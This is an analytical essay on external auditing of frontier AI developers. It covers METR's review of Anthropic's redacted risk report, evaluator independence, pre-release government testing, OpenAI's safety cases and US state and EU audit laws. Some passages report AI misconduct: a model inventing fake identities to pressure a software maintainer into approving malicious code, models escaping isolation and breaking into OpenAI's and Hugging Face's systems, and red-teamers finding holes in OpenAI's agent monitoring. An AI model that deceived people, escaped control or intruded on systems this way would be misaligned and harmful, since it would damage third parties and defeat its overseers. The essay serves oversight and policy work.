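In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, though one still short of a doubling (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup at just under a factor of two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

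In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. It also concerned only the speed-up due to AI, whereas METR's doubling covers all causes. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.8. Anthropic's fault was to report that it was on the reassuring side of the threshold without saying how close it was. An auditor can catch this kind of omission with little effort by reading the public and private versions side by side and listing every difference that would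 change a reader's view of the risk.

### The redactions

METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

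According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep rivals from using its confidential information to speed up their work. This plausibly explains much of the missing material. A rival that learned how Anthropic had overcome a bottleneck could skip months of failed experiments. If faster AI development is dangerous, helping rivals would also put the public at risk, which makes this argument stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets.

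But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a training method or an embarrassing forecast. In the EU, an outside checker has to examine whether a company had a valid reason for omitting something from its sustainability report. Here, METR could describe what was missing but couldn't overrule Anthropic. METR had been more comfortable with Anthropic's redactions a year earlier, when it read redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

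The danger of helping rivals is also no reason to keep the evidence from a regulator or a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second reader more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report, but supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He also infers from METR's wording that the redacted evidence for acceleration is stronger than the published evidence, and he may be right, but only someone who has read the redacted evidence can check.

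Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Showing the full report to one well-protected regulator seems worth that risk, but showing it to a dozen evaluators might not be.

Anthropic's reason, keeping secrets from rivals, fits another of its decisions poorly. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was already studying data on computing power, and Anthropic could have redacted the answer, so it didn't need to cancel the check to protect its secrets.

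### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

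His objection about authority is the most convincing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't tell its supervisor to drop a question halfway through an inspection. Staffing is also a limit. The November assessment took only about half a year of one person's work in total, and the company's models change every few months.

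The evidence on independence is more mixed. Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the August report and the redactions. METR also doesn't need Anthropic's money, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it does need access, and it admitted that criticising redactions could lead to it losing access in future, which gives even an unpaid evaluator a reason to be lenient.

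The prospect of a job at an AI developer can also put pressure on evaluators. One member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work. Disclosing this was good practice, but a fixed waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have reviewed would be better. Brundage and colleagues want such a period for moves in both directions.

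### Government testing before release

Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, but most of their access is voluntary too. Developers let Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release, but don't have to act on the findings.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 showed another weakness. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the British institute couldn't properly test whether the final configuration of the model's safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that it did. Developers often adjust safeguards until just before a launch, so a test result from even a few days earlier may not hold for the version that customers get.

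These tests can still reveal serious problems. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during one of the British institute's tests to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. A written exam would probably have missed this behaviour, but the maintainer hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

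Mowshowitz notes in *AI #172* that the US government told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Unpublished tests can still protect people if officials can delay a release or demand changes. Otherwise, only the developer can act on the results.

### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

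OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and public release, with separate safeguards for each. During research, models train without an internet connection. If monitoring detects a connection, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

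The protection that a 35-second stopping time provides depends on what is running. If 1,000 copies of a model each write 100 words a second, they can produce 3.5 million more words before they stop. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If staff take three hours to notice a problem, cutting the stopping time to five seconds would make almost no difference. A good safety case would therefore also include evidence about how quickly staff notice problems.

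The British institute examines a nearly finished model, briefly and from outside. OpenAI's approach covers the months before that, when the model may already be dangerous, but OpenAI itself writes the argument, gathers the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. The two approaches could work well together. For example, an institute could order a halt without warning and time it, or plant a fake escape attempt and see whether the monitors detect it. Claims as specific as "35 seconds" can be tested this way, which is a good reason to require them.

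In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR hadn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March also found new vulnerabilities.

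In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as four organisations that would work inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. Staff from three of the four helped write the paper by Brundage and colleagues. They have relevant expertise, but also a stake in the growth of such work.

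### The Hugging Face incident

The strongest case for reviewing what happens inside developers comes from an incident at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test the full extent of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, though nobody had told them to target it.

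An audit limited to released products would almost certainly have missed the danger. The auditor would have tested a public model with its safeguards on and could have correctly found it satisfactory, but the break-in involved models with reduced safeguards in an internal test. Brundage and colleagues had argued months earlier that audits should cover internal use and a company's procedures, because a model can do harm without being released.

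An auditor with inside access could have asked whether the test environment had any route to the internet, who had approved the reduced safeguards and how quickly staff would notice an escape. She might not have found the particular fault, but two outsiders found new holes in OpenAI's monitoring in only three weeks, so a search of this kind has a reasonable chance of success.

OpenAI published its own account of the incident, and METR published a brief independent investigation of how the AI agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the incident to the US Senate. Senators therefore had an outside expert's view as well as the company's, although METR also depends on developers for access.

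Judging whether a company disclosed an incident promptly requires knowing when the models broke out, when staff noticed, and when the company told the victim. A developer could follow its disclosure policy fully and still leave a victim exposed for weeks if its staff were slow to notice the breakout. Hugging Face could check part of OpenAI's timeline against its own records. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's account. A duty to report incidents should therefore also cover those with no outside victim.

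### What a handful of willing companies can show

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR tested internal models and could read their reasoning, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could use. METR said that nothing it had to leave out was important to its conclusions, except where the public report noted otherwise.

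The pilot and the November assessment are good evidence that deep access is practical, because competing companies let the same evaluator see sensitive material and kept inviting it back. METR also found errors in Anthropic's reasoning and gaps in two companies' monitoring, which undermines the claim that only a developer's staff can understand its models well enough to judge them.

Voluntary outside reviews provide much less evidence about the industry as a whole than about the companies reviewed. A company that expects a bad review can decline one, and the companies that agree may be the most careful. Suppose four of ten developers accept a review and one of the four has a serious fault. Between 10% and 70% of all ten could have such a fault, depending on the six that nobody examined. More detailed reports on the first four wouldn't narrow that range.

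These reviews also don't show how much safer they make a company. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed or revised some things after METR's criticism, but nobody knows what they would have done without it, and there is no comparison group like the one in Gujarat. METR also does so many of these reviews that if its methods miss a kind of problem, its reviews of all four companies will miss it too, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should.

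## What the laws of 2025 and 2026 require, and who should start an audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large developers to have a yearly outside audit starting in January 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act in July 2026, arguing that states had to protect people because the federal government was "unwilling to step in", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

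No other state requires outside audits of the companies that train the most capable models. California and New York make those companies publish their safety plans, and California has also begun to regulate their potential auditors. The table compares these laws with the EU's AI Act, the US government's testing scheme and a California bill introduced in December 2026. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that California designates to assess AI systems. A notified body is a testing organisation that an EU country has approved.

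| Law | Trigger | Who commissions the check | Who may perform it | What the public sees | What only regulators see | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue; yearly from 2028 | Developer | Competent outsider with no financial interest in the developer | Safety framework, model reports, redacted audit report | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
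| California SB 53 | Same thresholds; since January 2026 | Developer, if it wants one | Anyone | Safety framework, model reports | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds; from January 2027 | Developer, if it wants one | Anyone | Safety framework, model reports | Incident reports, risk assessments | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
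| California SB 813 | None; audits are voluntary | Any AI company | IVO | No duty to publish findings | IVO's yearly report on its methods and funding, which legislators also get | Loss of IVO status |
| California AB 1405 | Sale of certain audits; from 2029 | Company under audit | Registered auditor | Registry of auditors | Information from investigations of auditors | Removal from the registry, referral for enforcement |
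| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Listed uses, such as hiring | Provider | Usually the provider; sometimes a notified body | Entry in an EU database for most listed uses | Technical file, on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Over 10^25 operations, in most cases | Provider; the EU's AI Office can step in | Provider, AI Office or its experts | Summary of training data | Model documentation, serious incidents | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
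| US federal review | Developer's consent | Developer and government together | Government testers | No duty to publish | Test results | None for declining |
| California Assure Act (bill) | Over 10^25 operations; strictest duties above $100 million a year in research spending | State | Evaluators the state assigns | Safety framework | Incident reports within 24 hours | Fines, emergency orders |

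The operations in the table are the basic arithmetic steps of training, and the Illinois count includes later fine-tuning. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds the thresholds materially the same in the three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives different figures for New York, but they match the RAISE Act before its amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended version as part of the same template.

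A new company could train an enormous model before it sold anything, and a revenue threshold would exempt it from the heaviest duties in all three states. The Assure Act's threshold for research spending would cover it.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A hiring program that wrongly rejected 100,000 nurses would therefore fall outside the Act.

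From 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects its model weights and manages models it uses internally. It must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risk from internal use. The auditor examines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties. Her signed report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest.

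The statute limits this audit to compliance with Section 10, although Latham & Watkins describe it as covering the whole Act. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, and whistleblower protection is in Section 20. An auditor who interpreted the audit's scope narrowly could therefore give a clean report to a developer that had failed to report an incident.

The Act sets no minimum standard for most of the framework's ten topics, so a developer that promises less has less to comply with and fewer ways to fail an audit. The same perverse incentive discourages companies from publishing candid risk assessments.

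Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule could make the audit much more useful, because an auditor checking compliance would have to compare the company's public claims with its internal records. METR did something similar when it read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Auditors might avoid this work because people can dispute what counts as misleading, so the state should make clear that it expects them to do it.

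The auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require her to read this material on its premises and forbid her to copy it or take notes. These limits reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for her to defend a finding later, because the company she criticised has the only copy of the evidence.

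The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer chooses what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The statute lets the attorney general and the state's emergency agency see the report on request, but only in redacted form.

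This seems to be a flaw in the Act, because the attorney general has to decide whether the developer broke the law. The Act exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to hold some. Letting officials read the full text on the developer's premises would solve most of the problem without creating another copy for someone to steal.

The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although few such standards exist for frontier AI. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors. Financial auditors may lack the technical expertise, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. The Act bars the auditor and developer from having financial interests in each other, and bars payments that depend on the audit's result. It has no provision for licensing or inspecting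 auditors, and only developers can be fined under it.

### Whether the fines are large enough

Skipping the whole audit is easy to detect because the report would be missing from the developer's website, so the fine only has to exceed what the developer saves. A $1 million fine exceeds the cost of a level 1 audit on the assurance scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. A level 2 audit could cost as much as the maximum first fine or more, but a second missed audit could bring a further fine of $3 million. These fines are probably large enough to get audits done if the attorney general asks for something near the maximum.

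The fines are far too small to deter a profitable violation that is hard to detect. Suppose a framework promises three weeks of testing before a release, and skipping the tests would earn the developer $20 million in earlier sales. If there is a 10% chance that anyone finds out, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make skipping them unprofitable. Illinois can impose only $1 million for a first violation, which is about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company the Act covers. Even if detection were certain, the developer would still make more money by skipping the tests.

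Fines could reach $58 million if a court counted 20 broken promises as separate violations, with a maximum of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 19. The published report might do more damage than the fine, since customers and insurers could read about each deviation that wasn't redacted. The Act doesn't give injured people a right to sue, but their lawyers could use the report in a case under other laws.

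The EU's percentage cap scales better with company size. For a company with $50 billion in worldwide turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, so a 10% chance of detection makes the expected fine up to $150 million. A developer would then lose money by skipping the tests in the example. Illinois could easily amend its law to use a percentage cap, and this wouldn't burden smaller companies more.

### Disclosure first in California, New York and Virginia

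California's SB 53 became the model for the other state laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind it. AI changes so fast that legislating early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. It leaves companies to design their own risk management and lets the government check their claims.

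So far the law relies much more on trusting developers than on checking them. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but Latham & Watkins interprets this as requiring a company to write its own policy, not to have an audit. A company that plans only modest use of third parties could apparently comply by describing those plans accurately.

Its rules on incidents have a similar weakness. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three require a report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says it is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models met the threshold for a report. Most of what the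 public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

Illinois's shorter reporting deadline is of little use if developers can decide that an incident doesn't count, and the law may still let them. Under its definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue for weeks about whether models that escaped during a hacking test met those conditions.

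New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and adds fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it requires no outside audit. Virginia's SB 384 only requires state officials to study whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what effect it would have, according to DLA Piper.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary system for AI audits. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) is misleading on this point. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or selling AI. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the framework voluntary in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess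 Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report on its methods, funding and governance. The report doesn't have to include its findings about any AI system, so the public might not learn that a model failed.

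Companies may still want the audit for use in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is a sensible compromise because full immunity would lead developers to seek the most lenient IVO, while an audit with no legal weight would give a cautious company less reason to buy one.

AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by January 2029. Only registered people will then be able to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which SB 813 defines as a check of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model can help build a weapon might not count as a covered audit, so the people running it might not need to register.

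Legislators also weakened AB 1405's rule on changing jobs. Earlier drafts barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the final digest, the bill prohibits auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while the audit is under way. It also replaces the ban on recent employees with a general rule against relationships that would reasonably impair independence.

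People move quickly between the few organisations in this field. By the time Ziosi's report came out, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, and nobody has suggested that these people did anything wrong. But the moves make a waiting period for auditors more important, so California should restore the 12-month rule.

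The laws' dates are also poorly coordinated. Illinois audits begin in January 2028, about when California must finish its criteria for IVOs and a year before it must open its registry. The first compulsory audits will therefore take place before either state has much experience telling good auditors from bad ones.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers many ordinary uses of AI that the American frontier laws don't cover. It classifies AI for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, among other uses, as high-risk. For most of the listed uses, the provider, usually the company that sells the system, does the conformity assessment itself and declares that the system meets the Act's requirements. The vendor of the hospital's hiring program would therefore assess its own program.

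Providers need an outside check in two main cases. One is biometric technology, such as face recognition, when the provider hasn't fully applied approved European standards. The other is AI in products that already need a notified body's approval, such as many medical devices.

This division reflects where Europe already had certifiers more than where the harm is greatest. The Act's preamble justifies limiting the role of outside assessors in an initial phase partly on the grounds that they have little experience beyond product safety. That is a fair reason to start slowly. But a job applicant whom a hiring program rejects cannot inspect the program, and she cannot rely much on the vendor's self-assessment.

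The Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A 2025 code of practice also commits its signatories to use outside evaluators in many cases, with exceptions such as when a developer can't find anyone qualified.

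The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and lawmakers settled on December 2027 and August 2028. A delay is better than forcing companies to certify themselves against unfinished standards, but until the duties apply, people subject to these systems don't get the protection they would provide.

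### Federal testing and the Assure Act

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government can get access to models up to 30 days before release, and that the order explicitly denies creating a licence. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Developers that saw this might not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

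The arrangement gives officials influence without published criteria. A developer can't tell in advance what would fail, and outsiders can't tell whether officials acted on safety evidence or for some other reason. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secrecy is reasonable for test questions about weapons, but not for the rules of the process.

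The voluntary review could not replace the Illinois audit either. The Illinois emergency agency may let developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires independent audits. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, might qualify. DLA Piper reports that it would have the federal government license and oversee IVOs, which large developers would hire. The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had introduced it by early December.

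California legislators introduced a stricter proposal on 7 December. Under the Assure Act, or AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. Developers would have to assess models before internal use and before release. They would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, and one hour if it put lives at imminent risk. A state office could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

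In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement", and endorses it, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. He reports that California's attorney general is a co-sponsor and that several OpenAI employees like the bill, though they don't speak for the company. The bill's biggest change is to who selects the evaluator. In METR's review of Anthropic, the company could drop a question halfway through. An evaluator assigned by the state would be in a much stronger position, provided the final law gives the state, not the company, control over the assignment.

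### What companies, critics and the public want

Some leading developers asked for compulsory checks years before these laws. In its 2023 reply to NTIA, OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, comparing them to aviation and drug manufacturing. In its own reply, Anthropic recommended compulsory external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, before the release of advanced systems. Both companies would benefit from public trust and could afford the cost more easily than a new rival. Their proposals deserve close scrutiny for that reason, though they would also have bound both companies.

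BSA, the software trade association, prefers that the law require internal impact assessments of high-risk uses, and argues that outside audits need agreed standards first. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, has long argued that the law should judge an algorithm's operators by its outcomes and by whether they can verify that it works as intended and correct any harm. This would let companies choose their methods.

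A regulator can judge a hiring program well by measuring its selection rates after a few months. Judging by outcomes works badly for a model that could cause one enormous accident, because the first bad outcome might be the one the law was meant to prevent.

According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce argued against AB 1405, calling the bill "premature" because auditors had no objective standards or professional framework. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". In response, the bill's author accepted an amendment requiring auditors to document any claims about how well their methods work.

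The amendment should expose empty marketing, but a buyer can't use it to tell which of two documented methods is better. Auditors learn what a standard should contain by doing audits, so waiting for complete standards would delay the work needed to write them. In the meantime, legislators can require checks of specific claims.

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argues that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise. It also warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, that future uses are hard to predict and that experts disagree about the main risks. A useful audit law must therefore require that the test measure something relevant, that the auditor examine the system as people will use it, and that the report state which risks the auditor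 left out.

Surveys show wide support for outside checks but don't settle who should run them. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what developers of very advanced AI should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that these developers should commission third-party audits of their models. The statements were about good practice, not legal duties, and people worried about AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

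Gallup surveyed about 3,100 US adults in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Of those surveyed, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, over developing AI faster with fewer rules. And 72% said independent experts should test AI for safety, far more than chose the government or AI companies. Respondents didn't have to say who would choose or pay those experts, which is what most of the political disagreement is about.

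### Audits that the developer starts

The developer can start an audit sooner than anyone else, because it knows about a model months before the public does. It also has the best access and can delay the release if the auditor finds something. Its motives include finding faults early, reassuring customers and, from 2028 in Illinois, obeying the law. It can also afford the audit, since a $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois Act covers.

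An audit is least independent when the company itself starts it. The company can choose an agreeable auditor, define the questions narrowly and schedule the work for a quiet month. Illinois law prevents it from paying more for a good result, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. The trial in Gujarat suggests how much that freedom can distort an audit. Companies also tend to choose questions about risks their staff already worry about, so the contract may leave out a danger they have overlooked.

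### Audits that the government starts

Only a government can reliably examine a company that would rather refuse, because it can compel access. It can also order the same test at every developer, so the sample isn't limited to volunteers. Taxpayers could fund the work, or developers could pay through a levy. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running its Act, but that charge doesn't cover the audits.

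Officials don't depend on a developer for fees, but they have other conflicts. A government that wants its companies to win a race with China may not want to delay a promising model, and one that dislikes a particular company could use safety tests to punish it. People with the necessary skills can also earn much more in industry. Governments tend to focus on weapons and cyberattacks, so a national testing office might never examine the hiring program.

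Publishing the criteria for starting an audit would limit political abuse. For example, the law could require an audit whenever a model passes a capability threshold or a developer reports a serious incident. Officials would then have less discretion about whom to examine, and a court could check whether they had followed the rule.

### Audits that buyers and insurers start

A hospital that buys a hiring program will lose money if the program recommends bad nurses, so it has a direct reason to ask for evidence. It can refuse to buy unless the contract grants access. Large buyers have the most influence. StateScoop reports that California now requires companies seeking state AI contracts to address bias, civil-rights violations and harmful content. A small clinic is unlikely to get such terms from a large vendor.

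Insurers can do this for many buyers at once, and an insurer with money at risk has a better reason to be strict than an auditor who gets the same fee whatever happens. Nineteenth-century boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect the machines they covered, because an explosion cost them money. Some start-ups now sell insurance for AI agents together with an audit against their own standard.

But the insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $50 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $500,000. It wouldn't spend more than that on preventing the accident, even if $5 million of inspections would remove the risk. Insurers can also exclude AI from their policies, which leaves them no reason to inspect it. Buyers, too, have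 little financial reason to prevent losses that fall on others, since the hospital doesn't bear the losses of the applicants it never hires.

### Audits that independent researchers start

Researchers often study problems that nobody with a commercial interest wants studied. They don't need a contract to test a public product, and a foundation or university can pay them. In the online discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be a nuisance but wouldn't threaten its survival. Such a loss would usually threaten the survival of a company whose income comes from audits.

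Because these researchers are independent, they usually can't see internal models, training data or incident logs, and a developer can close their accounts if their tests break its terms of use. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed a letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing from account bans and lawsuits. Coverage is also uneven, since a famous chatbot attracts dozens of studies while an obscure program that ranks nurses may attract none. A finding of "no fault" is also hard to publish.

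### Audits that affected people start

A rejected applicant has the strongest motive to complain about a hiring program but the least ability to investigate it. Even if she knew that software had ranked her and could pay for an audit, the vendor would not have to give her auditor access to the program.

If the program wrongly rejects an extra 5% of women, one woman can't tell, but a union or a regulator that collects 2,000 cases probably can. Complaints are most useful for visible, repeated harm, and least useful for harm that hasn't happened yet. A regulator that relies on complaints alone can miss most violations, as happened under New York City's hiring law.

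The new laws give the public only a small role. In Illinois, anyone can report a critical safety incident, but the state must review only the reports from developers; reviewing those from the public is optional. Employees have more useful information. The Act lets employees who handle these safety risks report a violation or a specific danger to the state, and large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel. The Act doesn't require an extra audit after a credible report, and adding that requirement would be a cheap improvement.

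### Separating the trigger, the choice of auditor and the bill

None of these five has the motive, access and independence to do everything, but the work can be divided. One party can start the audit, another can choose the auditor, and a third can pay. Illinois law requires the audit, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under SB 813, the company decides whether to start an audit, chooses the auditor and pays, but the state decides who qualifies as an IVO. Under the Assure Act, the state would start the audit and choose the evaluator.

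For catastrophic risks from the largest models, the Assure Act has the best arrangement. The public bears most of the harm, so the company shouldn't decide whether there is an audit or who does it. The company can still pay through a state fund, so that no auditor depends on the goodwill of the company she is examining. If six developers each paid $1.5 million a year, the fund could buy six audits at $1.25 million each and have $1.5 million left for surprise checks and repeat tests.

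The law should also require audits when certain events occur, because a company that releases four models a year could release three of them between yearly audits. A serious incident, a large jump in capability, a weakened safety framework or a credible report from an employee would each justify an extra audit. Researchers and the public could also submit evidence, and the regulator would have to give reasons if it declined to act.

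Ordinary commercial software needs a lighter audit system than frontier models do. A hospital that uses a program to hire nurses, or the hospital's insurer, can start an audit of whether the program picks good ones, because they lose money if it doesn't. They have less reason to look for discrimination, so a regulator should be able to order that audit and bill the vendor. Applying the full system for frontier models to every hiring program would use up the supply of auditors and bankrupt some small vendors for little benefit.

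### Who would oversee the auditors

When the state assigns auditors, their quality matters more because a company can no longer replace a bad one. An early version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and another for systems that go substantially beyond them. The final law dropped the commission and gave duties to an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

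The engineers know the technology, and rivals have some reason to expose each other's weak tests. But the rivals also share an interest in standards they can all pass. The agency could reduce the risk of standards that are too easy by publishing the working groups' disagreements as well as their conclusions.

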